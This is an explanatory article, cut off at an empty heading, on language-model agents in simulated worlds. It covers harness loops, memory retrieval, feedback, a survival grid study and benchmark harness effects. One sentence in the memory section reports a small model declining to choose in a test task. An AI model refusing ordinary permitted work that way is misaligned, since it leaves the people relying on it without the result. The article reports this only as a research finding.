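# Language-model agents in simulated worlds: memory, feedback, bodies and survival

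## How a language model is made to act in a simulated world

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly gives a language model a description of a situation and carries out the action the model outputs. In many studies, the situation is set in a simulated world, which is software with its own state and rules. The agent's action changes that world, and the next description includes the change. These worlds include text-only households, mock shopping sites, small towns, Minecraft maps and grids containing food. Researchers can easily rerun a simulation with one part changed, and an agent's mistakes in it don't hurt anyone.

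The language model inside the agent is a neural network that its developer has trained, mostly on human writing, to continue text. A good deal of ordinary code surrounds the network. People who read the transcripts easily credit the network with work that the code did, so judging what these agents can do requires knowing which part did what.

### What happens in one call

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and returns a text. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write this as a function, f(p) → a, where f is the model, p the prompt and a the answer. Running the model does not change its weights, the numbers set during training, and the model has nowhere else to store what happened. If a second prompt refers back to the first answer, it has to contain that answer.

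A language model doesn't remember a conversation from one call to the next. Chat products hide this from users by sending the earlier conversation along with each new message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its interface for programmers as stateless by default and tells them to send the full history with every request. That history has to fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at one call, and a long enough conversation will exceed it.

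Language models also have trouble keeping track of changing facts within a single call. Van Duijn and colleagues, drawing on experiments from 2024 and 2025, describe models that play a board game against themselves. Pieces vanish or appear between moves, and the models give a plausible reason for each illegal move. This is a good reason to keep the board in conventional code and ask the model only for the next move, which is roughly how simulated worlds work.

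### The harness and the loop

The harness is the code around the model that builds its prompts, stores its notes, offers its tools and executes its actions. Software engineers had "test harnesses" long before language models, and many papers on agents say "scaffold" for the same thing. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, the formula "agent = model + harness" became popular only in early 2026. In a simulated world the harness runs a loop:

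1. It reads from the simulation whatever this agent may perceive.
2. It builds a prompt from that observation, the rules, any stored notes and the permitted actions.
3. The model returns a text that names an action.
4. The harness picks the action out of the text and passes it to the simulation.
5. The simulation applies its rules and updates its state.
6. The harness stores a record, and the loop starts again.

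*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call as the simplest case of an agent, one that takes no external action. An agent's harness controls when a run stops and what happens after an error, so two agents with the same model can behave quite differently.

Computer scientists have a standard formal description of an agent in a world that it sees only in part, the partially observable Markov decision process. In the version that *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) uses, the world at step t has a state sₜ, hidden from the agent. The agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ. Its history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, oₜ) lists everything it has observed and done so far. Three rules then generate a run:

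```
aₜ   ~ π(· | hₜ)          the policy: history → action
sₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | sₜ, aₜ)      the transition rule: state and action → next state
oₜ₊₁ ~ Ω(· | sₜ₊₁)        the observation rule: next state → what the agent sees
```

The sign ~ means "is drawn at random from", the dot stands for any possible outcome, and the probabilities depend on whatever follows the bar. "Markov" refers to the second line, where the next state depends only on the present state and action.

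A language-model agent's policy π has two components, the model and the scaffold (or harness), which *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) writes separately. The model receives only a prompt that the harness extracts from hₜ, so whatever the harness leaves out cannot affect the action. The boundary between harness and world is partly a convention. That paper treats tools as part of the environment, while *Harness Engineering* treats them as part of the harness.

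### One turn in full

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) includes one complete turn by Agent0, one of 24 agents alive at that point in the simulation. The agents live on a 30 by 30 grid, where they gather energy and die when they run out.

The simulation stores Agent0's position, energy (343 units), age (20 steps) and the food around it in its own variables, not in the language model.

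The harness turns these values into text. A system prompt, the same for every agent, sets out the rules but does not tell the agent to stay alive. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, sending a message uses 1, and reproducing uses 150. Stepping onto an energy source gives the agent 50 units and depletes the source. An agent may share energy with others in view, or kill them and take theirs. It dies if its energy drops below zero.

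A second prompt, new at every step, describes Agent0's situation. It lists ten energy sources and four other agents by their position relative to Agent0, which is always at (0,0), so E=(1,-1) marks food one cell east and one cell north. The harness's designers chose this format, and the choice affects performance, since the models gathered two to three times as much energy from coordinate lists as from maps drawn in keyboard characters. The prompt then gives Agent0's energy, its age, an empty list of attackers and the last three memory notes. The model wrote those notes at earlier steps, and the harness saved them and pasted them back in. The newest note repeats the previous one word for word, then adds a sentence about "calculated movement to maximize energy acquisition".

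The prompt ends with a form where the model enters a summary, "thoughts and feelings", and one of six actions (move in one of four directions, stay, or reproduce). Below these are optional fields for sharing and attacking, a message of up to 250 characters and a new memory note of up to 1,000.

The model runs only at this point, and its reply describes a resource-rich area with no immediate threats. The reply gives "stay" as the action and "none" for both sharing and attacking. It also includes a message telling the neighbours that Agent0 is holding its position, and a note for later, "Strategic positioning achieved for comprehensive resource collection." Masumori and Ikegami ran all their models at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the choice of words partly random, so the same prompt could have produced a different move.

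The harness then reads the completed form, and the simulation deducts the listed amounts: one unit for staying and one for the message. Agent0 ends the turn with 341 units. It collects no food because it would have to step onto a source, and the nearest was two moves away. The new note enters the next prompt as the most recent of three, and the oldest is permanently removed.

An agent with 343 units of energy loses little by standing still for a turn. But when an agent writes a note about maximizing energy and then takes an action that gathers none, that is a reason to judge these agents by what changes in the world and to treat their prose as a separate kind of data. The prompt's wording also needs careful reading, because the model has only the prompt to go on. Masumori and Ikegami's main text describes a view of 5 by 5 cells, which would reach two cells in each direction, with agents dying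 at zero energy. The printed prompt lists objects three cells away and puts death below zero.

### Chatbots, trained agents, scripts and Sugarscape

A chatbot may run on the same model as an agent, and the code that resends the conversation is a kind of harness. But the chatbot has no simulated world. Its replies go to a person, and no transition rule computes their effects.

A reinforcement-learning agent that learns from scratch starts without language. It acts in a world and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights to make rewarded actions more likely. The agent may need thousands or millions of attempts to become skilled. A language-model agent usually starts with fixed weights and information from its training text, such as that desk lamps tend to stand on desks.

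Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, measured how far that head start goes. They put a model with frozen weights, Google's PaLM-540B, into ALFWorld, a text household with chores to do, and showed it two worked examples of each type of chore. With the best of six sets of examples the agent succeeded in 71% of 134 unfamiliar games, and the average over the six was 57%. The best run of BUTLER, an agent that had learned by imitating 100,000 expert runs for each type of chore, reached 37%. In WebShop, a mock store with 1.18 million products, one worked example was enough for 40% of purchases to meet every requirement. Agents that had learned from 1,012 human demonstrations managed 29%, with or without further reinforcement learning, and human experts 60%. (None of the trained rivals had started from scratch, since all of them had people or experts to copy.)

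The reason for that success is in dispute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes it to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, and reports that changes as trivial as using synonyms in the examples affected performance. If that is right, the success rates are still accurate, but the prompt's author supplied more of the skill than they suggest. The contrast with reinforcement learning has also weakened since, because developers now apply it to language models too, though the two kinds of agent still have different starting points. In *EnvRL* (2026), for example, the policy's trainable parameters are those of the language model itself.

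A scripted video game character follows responses that a designer wrote for situations they foresaw. Agent0 also has a fixed set of actions, but nobody wrote down which action to take in which situation.

Language-model agents most closely resemble the rule-based agents of classical social simulation. The best-known example is Sugarscape, from Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*. *The Specification of Sugarscape* (Kehoe, 2015) restates its rules in a formal notation. The world is a square grid whose edges wrap around. Each cell holds sugar up to a fixed limit and grows it back over time. Every agent has a store of sugar, a metabolism (the amount it burns per step) and a range of vision. The simulation removes an agent when its sugar runs out or it reaches its maximum age.

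The documentation for one Sugarscape implementation, *Sugarscape Leicester*, describes the movement rule. The agent looks in the four compass directions as far as its vision reaches and selects the vacant cell with the most sugar, or the closest such cell if there is a tie. It moves there, adds the sugar to its store and subtracts its metabolism. If the store is then zero or less, the agent dies. Agents start with 5 to 25 units of sugar, a vision of 1 to 6 cells and a metabolism of 1 to 4, so an agent with 5 units and a metabolism of 4 dies after two steps without food.

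A Sugarscape agent in Agent0's place would be easy to predict. It cannot see diagonally, but there is food two cells away due east and due west, so with a vision of two or more it would move to one of those cells and eat. Agent0 instead stayed where it was and wrote a message to the colony.

That predictability made Sugarscape useful. Researchers used it to show how inheritance affects the distribution of wealth and how disease moves through a population, and they could trace each pattern to a few written rules. But Kehoe found no general agreement on what some of the rules meant, and a simulation gives different results when its agents move one at a time than when they all move at once. Once a language model chooses the actions, researchers can no longer read the rule that connects what an agent sees to how it moves. A pattern in the population might then come from the grid, the wording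 of the prompt or the human writing the model was trained on. The grid may also differ from classical Sugarscape's, which allows only one agent per cell. Agent0's local view shows agents 7 and 16 in the same cell.

### History

The present line of work goes back to 2022. Yao and colleagues credit Inner Monologue, a robot-planning system from earlier that year, as the first such closed loop, in which reports from the environment were fed back into a language model's prompt. They then let the model write "thoughts" between its actions. Formally, they added L, the set of all texts, to the set of possible actions A. A thought changes nothing in the world, but it stays in the context, where it can influence later steps. In ALFWorld, the best prompt without thoughts had a success rate of 45%, compared with 71% for the best prompt with them. Agent0's form also has a line for thoughts, but only the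 memory note is kept in the next prompt. Two further systems appeared in 2023: Generative Agents, a simulated town whose inhabitants plan and remember, and Voyager, an agent that explores Minecraft and builds up skills.

### Two questions

Researchers have since added larger memories, reports of failure, bodies and energy budgets to this loop. They can often find out how an addition changes the agent's behaviour by removing it, but it is harder to know what the change is evidence of. van Duijn and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for systems that use feedback from the world to adapt how they act, and the loop alone does not guarantee that. The agent's language is not conclusive evidence either. One of Agent0's notes mentions the need to "maintain colony viability". The rules in its prompt had mentioned death, the harness had included a request for feelings and the model's own earlier notes,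 and the model had been trained on a great deal of human writing about scarcity. The phrase could be a sign that something was at stake for Agent0, or a likely continuation of the text it was given.

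## Memory: how past events reach the next decision

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so past events can affect an agent's next decision only through the prompt. External memory is a set of records that the harness stores in a file or database, outside the model's weights and context window, and copies into later prompts.

You can't tell from an agent's answer whether a fact came from its memory records or from the model's weights. In the simulated town of *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), one character said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*. The neighbour shared a name with the eighteenth-century economist, and the claim about the book came from the model's training, not from anything she had learned in the town.

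Researchers often borrow psychologists' terms for what an agent stores. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), episodic memory holds records of particular tasks, semantic memory holds knowledge about the world, and procedural memory holds rules, which may be in the model's weights or in written guidelines.

### Four designs

The simplest design is a short rolling note like Agent0's. Each new note replaces the oldest, so an older fact is kept only if the model copies it forward. Many harnesses treat the transcript the same way, dropping the oldest turns when the context window fills. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) lists this policy as first-in, first-out.

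A searchable stream keeps every record, and the agent retrieves only the few relevant to its present situation. The full history can then be far longer than the context window, but the agent depends on the search to find the right records.

Another option, called compaction, is to have the model summarise its old turns and continue from the summary. This keeps the gist of a long run in a small space, but any detail the summary omits is lost unless the harness has saved the original elsewhere.

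A linked graph stores people, places, facts or notes as nodes and the relations between them as links. A-Mem is one such system. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests it against simpler designs. A-Mem links each new note to five similar ones, and a language model may then revise the descriptions of those five. A search returns the best matches and the notes linked directly to them.

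### Generative Agents

Park and colleagues' town, Smallville, had 25 inhabitants and resembled the game The Sims. All the characters ran on the same model, gpt-3.5-turbo, and each began as a one-paragraph description. John Lin's paragraph describes him as a pharmacist who loves his family and has known the couple next door for a few years. The harness split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each piece as a memory. It added everything the character later perceived to the same list, the memory stream, as English sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty." The harness also recorded when it created and last retrieved each entry.

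When a character has to act, the harness scores the memories against the current situation:

```
score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance
```

Recency is 0.995 to the power h, where h is the number of game hours since the harness last retrieved the memory. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory enters the stream. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. Relevance is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the memory and the current situation. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

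The three quantities have different ranges, so the harness rescales each one to run from 0 to 1. A value x becomes (x − min) / (max − min), where min and max are the lowest and highest values among the memories. Park and colleagues set all three weights α to 1. The harness then adds the top-scoring memories to the prompt until it is full.

This example and its numbers are invented. A neighbour asks a character called Ana what is happening at the café on Saturday, and Ana has three memories.

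| Invented memory | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Similarity to question | Rescaled recency + importance + relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana wiped the kitchen counter | 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Ana heard that the café is holding a party on Saturday | 30 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.65 + 0.43 + 1.00 | 2.08 |
| Ana broke up with her boyfriend | 100 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.00 + 1.00 + 0.17 | 1.17 |

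The party memory has a raw recency of 0.995³⁰, or about 0.860. The counter memory has 0.995 and the break-up memory 0.606, so the party memory's rescaled recency is (0.860 − 0.606) / (0.995 − 0.606), or 0.65. The party memory ranks first overall by a wide margin, and the model can answer the question.

Suppose the neighbour asks whether Ana has a date for Saturday, and the similarities become 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60. The party's score falls to 1.71 and the break-up's rises to 2.00. If the prompt has room for only one memory, it omits the party, and the model has to answer with no indication that the party's record is still in the stream.

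The formula also has a side effect. Retrieving a memory resets its clock, which makes the harness more likely to retrieve it again.

Observations alone gave the characters a poor basis for judgement. When a user asked Klaus Mueller, a student, which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with, he named Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he only saw in passing, because the stream held more encounters with Wolfgang than with anyone else. Park and colleagues therefore added reflection, a step in which the model writes general conclusions from the records. Reflection starts when the importance scores of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. The model receives the 100 newest records and writes the three most salient questions that can be answered from them. The harness searches the stream with each question, and the model uses the results to write five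 insights, citing the supporting records by number. The harness stores these insights in the stream as memories, so later reflections can build on them. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

Without planning, the model picked each action separately and sent Klaus to lunch at 12:00, at 12:30 and again at 1:00. In the full design, the model first drafts the day in five to eight blocks, then divides the blocks into hours and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The harness also stores the plan in the memory stream. As the character perceives new things, the harness prompts the model to decide whether the character should continue with the plan or react. If the character reacts, the model makes a new plan from that moment on.

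### The ablation

Park and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes a component to see what it contributed. After two game days, they interviewed the characters with 25 questions about themselves, their memories, their plans, their reactions to sudden events and their deeper views of other people. They collected answers from the full architecture and from three versions with parts of the memory stream switched off. Crowdworkers wrote a fifth set of answers, each in the voice of one character after watching a replay of its life and inspecting its memory stream. One hundred people recruited online then ranked the five versions from most to least believable. Park and colleagues converted the ranks into ratings with TrueSkill, a relative of the Elo system in chess.

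| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, planning or reflection | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the bottom two versions. The paper also reports a gap of eight standard deviations between the top and bottom versions, but these standard deviations measure TrueSkill's uncertainty about each rating. That uncertainty shrinks as comparisons accumulate, so the figure is a poor measure of how much the behaviour differed.

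The evaluators judged how believable the answers were, not how accurate or competent. They could look up the character's records, but a false detail doesn't necessarily make an answer less believable. Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, knew that Sam Moore was running for mayor, but she added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. The crowdworkers' fourth place is also a reason for caution about the measure. Park and colleagues did not intend the crowdworkers' answers as a gold standard, but the crowdworkers had the character's whole history in front of them and still ranked below a version of the agent without plans or reflections. Fluent writing probably had a large effect on the rankings.

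Park and colleagues also never ran the weaker versions in the town. All four versions answered from memories that the full architecture had accumulated, because separate runs would have diverged and made comparison difficult. The ablation therefore tested interview answers, not behavior over several days. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, claims that in the ablation, agents without reflection degenerated into repetitive responses within 48 simulated hours, but Park and colleagues ran no such simulation.

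The interviews turned up cases of missed retrieval. Rajiv Patel had heard about Sam's candidacy but told the interviewer that he hadn't been following the election closely. Tom Moreno wasn't sure there was a Valentine's Day party, but he remembered what he meant to discuss with Isabella there. Retrieval had returned his plan for the party but not the conversation in which he heard about it.

### What stored experience adds to performance

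Later experiments used tasks that an agent can pass or fail. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested memory with three models in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text world of school science tasks. Each agent stored its experience over ten rounds of training tasks and then attempted tasks it had not seen. A ReAct agent, which keeps nothing from one task to the next, averaged 41% across the nine combinations of model and world. Agents with access to transcripts of earlier attempts averaged 53.5%, those that stored model-written lessons averaged 49.0%, and those that stored both averaged 49.3%.

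Memory helped on average, but digested memories helped less than raw transcripts. Wang and colleagues then built a design that keeps the transcripts, writes fresh guidance for a task when this seems useful, and discards the guidance afterwards. It averaged 59.9%. They also tested the effect of discarding the guidance directly. Llama-4-Scout succeeded in 54.7% of ALFWorld tasks when the harness discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it kept it, slightly below the 29.3% it achieved with no memory. A stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, lost only about three points when the guidance was kept. The size of the harm therefore depends on the model, and these results are for the researchers' own design.

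Wang and colleagues propose a loop they call error reproduction. Suppose an agent stores the lesson that mugs are always in the kitchen. It then searches only kitchens, and its transcripts fill up with kitchen searches. When the model writes new lessons from those transcripts, it may produce the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original. The researchers found associations between older and newer lessons that fit this account, but these don't show that one caused the other.

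Xiong and colleagues had already found a simpler version of the problem in agents that retrieve past cases as examples to follow. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output closely resembled the stored output, even if that output was wrong. They tested agents that query hospital records, predict a car's path and identify network attacks, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. The hospital agent answered 16.9% of queries correctly with a fixed set of 100 examples, 13.0% when it stored every attempt (over 2,400 records) and 38.9% when it stored only correct attempts (about 1,000 records). The driving agent's results followed the same order (40.5%, 32.5% and 50.9%), and the network agent's results hardly changed.

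The filter in the best condition compared each attempt with the answer key, which an agent in actual use doesn't have. Using a language model as the judge instead gave mixed results. The hospital agent reached 31.4%, but the driving agent reached only 37.0%, lower than with the fixed memory.

### Lost details and missed searches

When an agent fails to use something it once saw, the harness may have destroyed the information or the search may have missed it. Zhou and colleagues separated these causes by comparing six memory systems, which store summaries, extracted facts, linked notes or a layered graph, with a plain search of the original conversation. The systems were tested on answering questions about long chats, not on acting in a world. Plain search scored 78.0% on one set of 500 questions, and the best of the six systems scored 64.0%. On another set of 400, the scores were 56.2% and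 53.9%. Pasting in up to 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of the history without any search scored only 22.2% and 24.4%, so a larger context window did not replace selection, at least for the model they used.

They then bypassed the search and gave the model the stored items that came from the relevant parts of the conversation. Four of the six systems still did much worse than the original text, which suggests that they lost details while building the memory. The other two, A-Mem and MemoryBank, came close to the original text. Their information was intact, but they scored 21 to 22 points lower with their best ordinary search. Plain search had a similar gap. A-Mem also needed over three and a half hours of computing per conversation on the first set, while plain search needed no preparation by a language model.

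Organised memory helped more when the answering model was very small or the prompt very short, and the best memory system beat plain search at recognising questions whose answers were not in the conversation. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) adds tasks that require keeping a count or following a changing state. An agent that only searched its chat history consistently failed these tasks, and agents that organised their notes did better. This is probably because search finds passages that resemble the question, and a running total may not appear in any single passage.

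How much a lost detail matters depends on whether the agent can find it again. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested this with short artificial episodes in which the agent sees a fact early on and needs it many steps later to choose among ten options. When the harness kept the full history, a low-cost OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, was right in all 200 episodes. When the harness kept only recent turns, the model was still right in all 200 if it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 if it could not, about what guessing would give. A small Anthropic model, claude-haiku-5-5, scored zero in this last condition because it declined to choose.

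Adding one sentence to the prompt, inviting the model to repeat in each reply whatever it wanted to carry forward, raised gpt-6-luna's success rate from 7.5% to 28.5%. The model used the fact whenever its notes contained it, but they seldom did. When a summary replaced old turns and the prompt included the same invitation, the model succeeded in 92% of episodes where it had derived the fact from clues and 43% of those where it had only seen it. Lencevicius treats the summary results as exploratory, but they suggest that a summary can easily omit a detail whose use isn't yet apparent.

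Compaction may look harmless in many tests because the agent can often reread the original files and instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that two models with million-token windows did about equally well on long tasks whether the harness summarised their context at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Harsher methods, such as deleting the model's reasoning or having a smaller model write the summary, lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points on PaperBench, where agents try to replicate research papers, but didn't affect others. In real sessions, according to the same paper, much of the context consists of user instructions that exist nowhere else.

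### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harness scores

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, shows unusually clearly how memory affects an agent's score. The agent has to discover each game's rules, controls and goal by playing. Each observation is a 64-by-64 grid of cells, and according to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a simple rolling window of observations quickly uses up a model's context. Scores run from 0 to 100%. Credit for each completed level depends on how the agent's number of actions compares with a human baseline, and later levels count for more.

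In September 2026, ARC Prize published two headline scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
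|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, the gap is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited the 99.9% figure and described the benchmark as saturated. Many reports compared that figure with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, the older model had used the Standard harness, so the comparison changed both the model and the memory.

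The harnesses differ in three main ways. The Standard harness keeps the observations and the model's visible replies but discards the model's private reasoning after every action, while the Adapter feeds that reasoning back in the provider's own format. When the history gets too long, the Standard harness drops the oldest turns, while the Adapter has the model summarise them. Only the Standard prompt includes the note-taking invitation that Lencevicius used in his episodes.

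OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued two months earlier that the first two differences were lowering its models' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and turned on compaction. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, and it changed both settings together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

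Lencevicius separated the effects of summaries, notes and earlier reasoning, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The Standard harness averaged 9 points. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them raised the average to 63. Removing the invitation to take notes lowered it to 36, and adding the model's earlier reasoning raised it to 72. On these numbers, summaries and notes without earlier reasoning accounted for most of the gain. But he counted only one run per game in each condition, and he had chosen games with a large known gap. Two runs of one game under the same Standard settings scored 58 and 18. In another condition, counting a different run of that game would have moved the average from 36 to 50. The order of importance could easily change with more runs or another model.

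In the Standard column, Astra scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning (17.5%). This may be because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the Standard harness preserves, but ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation.

Other gains on the benchmark are harder to attribute to memory. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the 25 public games, in a harness that combined memory with tools for writing code and simulating the game. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) cautions that such gains may come from better tools instead of better memory.

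ARC Prize publishes both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models on the same plain interface and lets each model decide what to write down. The Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. Astra's 98.6% with the Adapter is good evidence that it could work out the games when its earlier work stayed available. Its 62.7% on the Standard harness also depends on how well it took notes, because they were all it could later see of its reasoning.

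### An agent with another agent's notes

If so much of an agent's competence is in its records, is its identity there too? Suppose that one night the harness swaps the memory streams of John Lin and Isabella Rodriguez and changes the names in them to match. The weights and code are unchanged, and John's figure is still in his bed. In the morning the harness plans his day from records of running a café, so he goes to Hobbs Cafe to set out pastries. His wife Mei still has records of a husband who runs a pharmacy. If she mentions the pharmacy, a search of his memory stream finds nothing about it. He would probably deny knowing of it, just as a character called Abigail denied knowing an acquaintance when Park and colleagues cut her off from her observations.

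We can't use the weights to identify John, because all 25 characters share them. His plans and relationships went with the notes, which favours the idea that he did too. In the seventeenth century, John Locke similarly imagined a prince's consciousness of his past entering a cobbler's body, and concluded that the prince goes where his memories go. But unlike the prince, John hadn't lived everything he remembered, since his memory of having known his neighbours for years came from a paragraph that a researcher wrote. Nothing in the retrieval step distinguishes an agent's own past from a borrowed one. Xiong and colleagues' network agent, for example, ran on GPT-4o-mini but started with 100 records that the larger GPT-4o had produced.

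An agent's records can also stay useful after its model is replaced. *From Experience to Strategy* (2025) replaced GPT-4o with Gemini-2.5-pro and kept the same memory graph, and the new model still did better with the graph than without it. A harness could copy John's memory stream into two characters, and both would have the same claim to be him. This makes it hard to treat the notes as the agent, though they plainly let it continue its projects.

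The same swap would change much less in Masumori and Ikegami's grid than in Smallville, where you would use the swapped notes to predict where a figure would go in the morning. Agent0 would have another agent's last three notes but keep its own position, age and 341 units of energy, the number that decides whether it dies. Any directions in the notes would be wrong, because the harness gives locations relative to each agent. After three new notes, the other agent's notes would be gone, except for whatever the model had copied from them.

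## Feedback: what changes after an action fails

An agent's memory holds only what it has already learned, and it learns a good deal from failed actions. Feedback is information about an action's result that can change later actions. Language-model agents get it in four main forms.

| Feedback | Example | What it alters | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The changed world | The drawer is now open and holds a keychain | The next prompt | Until the observation drops out of the context |
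| An error message | The game has no item called "acacia axe" | The next prompt, and any program the agent rewrites | One task, or longer if the harness stores the new program |
| The model's own critique | "I should have looked on desk 1" | The next prompt, or a stored lesson | Until the harness deletes the lesson |
| A reward used in training | 1 for a finished task, 0 otherwise | The weights | Every later run, until more training changes it |

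Only the reward changes the model itself. An agent's adaptations to error messages or critiques are stored in its prompts and files, so if the harness clears these, the agent is as likely to make the same mistake as it was at the start.

### Voyager: from an error to a stored program

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, had GPT-4 control a character in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools that let them reach better materials. GPT-4's weights stayed fixed. The harness ran this cycle:

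1. It gives GPT-4 the character's inventory, health, hunger and surroundings, along with its past successes and failures. GPT-4 proposes a next task that should be new but not too hard.
2. The harness searches a library of earlier programs and adds the five most relevant to the prompt. GPT-4 writes a program for the task.
3. The harness runs the program and collects the results. The game might report that a stick needs two more planks. The code interpreter might report that there is no such thing as an acacia axe, and GPT-4 then writes a program for a wooden axe.
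4. A second instance of GPT-4 gets the task and the character's current state. It judges whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to do.
5. GPT-4 rewrites the program using all of this feedback. After four unsuccessful rounds, the harness asks for a different task.
6. If the task is complete, the harness stores the program with a searchable description, and later programs can call it.

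In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents. It made its first wooden tool after 6 rounds on average and its first iron tool after 21. AutoGPT, a program that splits a goal into subgoals, took 92 and 135 rounds. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one of three runs. But the other agents had been designed for text tasks, and Wang and colleagues adapted them to Minecraft without giving them Voyager's system for choosing tasks.

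That system probably accounts for much of the gap. When the researchers replaced it with a random order of tasks, the number of items fell by 93%. Removing the GPT-4 critic cut the number by 73%, more than removing any other kind of feedback. Without the library, Voyager made wooden and stone tools about as quickly, but its progress levelled off later.

The 73% figure isn't good evidence that a model can correct itself by thinking again. The critic could read the inventory, so it could check for a shovel when the task was to make one. It also decided when to move on and which programs to store, so removing it took away those functions as well as its advice. Even with access to the inventory, it made mistakes, such as not recognising spider string as a sign that the character had beaten a spider.

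### Reflexion: from a failed attempt to a stored lesson

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) stores lessons as ordinary language instead of programs. An agent attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a language model reads the transcript and writes a lesson. The harness then resets the world, adds the lesson to the prompt and lets the agent try the same task again. The harness keeps at most three lessons.

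In one example, an ALFWorld agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It finds the mug on desk 1, which also has a lamp, but then walks to desk 2 and tries to use a lamp that isn't there. After this failure, the model writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt, the agent goes to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

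The lesson was wrong that the order of the search had caused the failure, and the agent still took the mug first in the successful attempt. The lesson helped because it included the lamp's location, and the reset had put everything back in the same place.

The agent that wrote lessons completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, 22 percentage points more than a ReAct agent that could also retry but wrote no lessons. ALFWorld signals only that a task is complete, so Shinn and colleagues needed another way to detect failure. In the version that reached 130, the harness stopped an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions.

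The signal was different in other tasks. For HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the harness compared each answer with the correct one. Lessons raised the accuracy of a GPT-4 ReAct agent from 39% to 51% on 100 questions. For programming, the harness ran up to six tests that GPT-4 had written. Accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on one set of Python problems but fell from 80% to 77% on another, where about 16% of the solutions that passed the model's tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on the first.

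An ablation on 50 hard Rust problems measured the effects of the tests and the lessons separately. GPT-4 solved 60% at its first attempt. With tests but no lessons it still solved 60%, with lessons but no tests 52%, and with both 68%. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, but the pattern suggests that the agent needed both test results showing that its program had failed and its own explanation of why. In WebShop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the lessons weren't helping. They concluded that the method does badly when a task requires a lot of exploration.

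On HotPotQA, Reflexion's agents scored eight points higher with a written lesson added than with the last transcript alone. *More Memory, Worse Agents* found that transcripts helped more than lessons. This may be because its agents faced new tasks, while Reflexion's agents retried a question they had just got wrong. A lesson such as "The lamp is on desk 1" is useful mainly in the room where it was learned.

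### Correction without an outside signal

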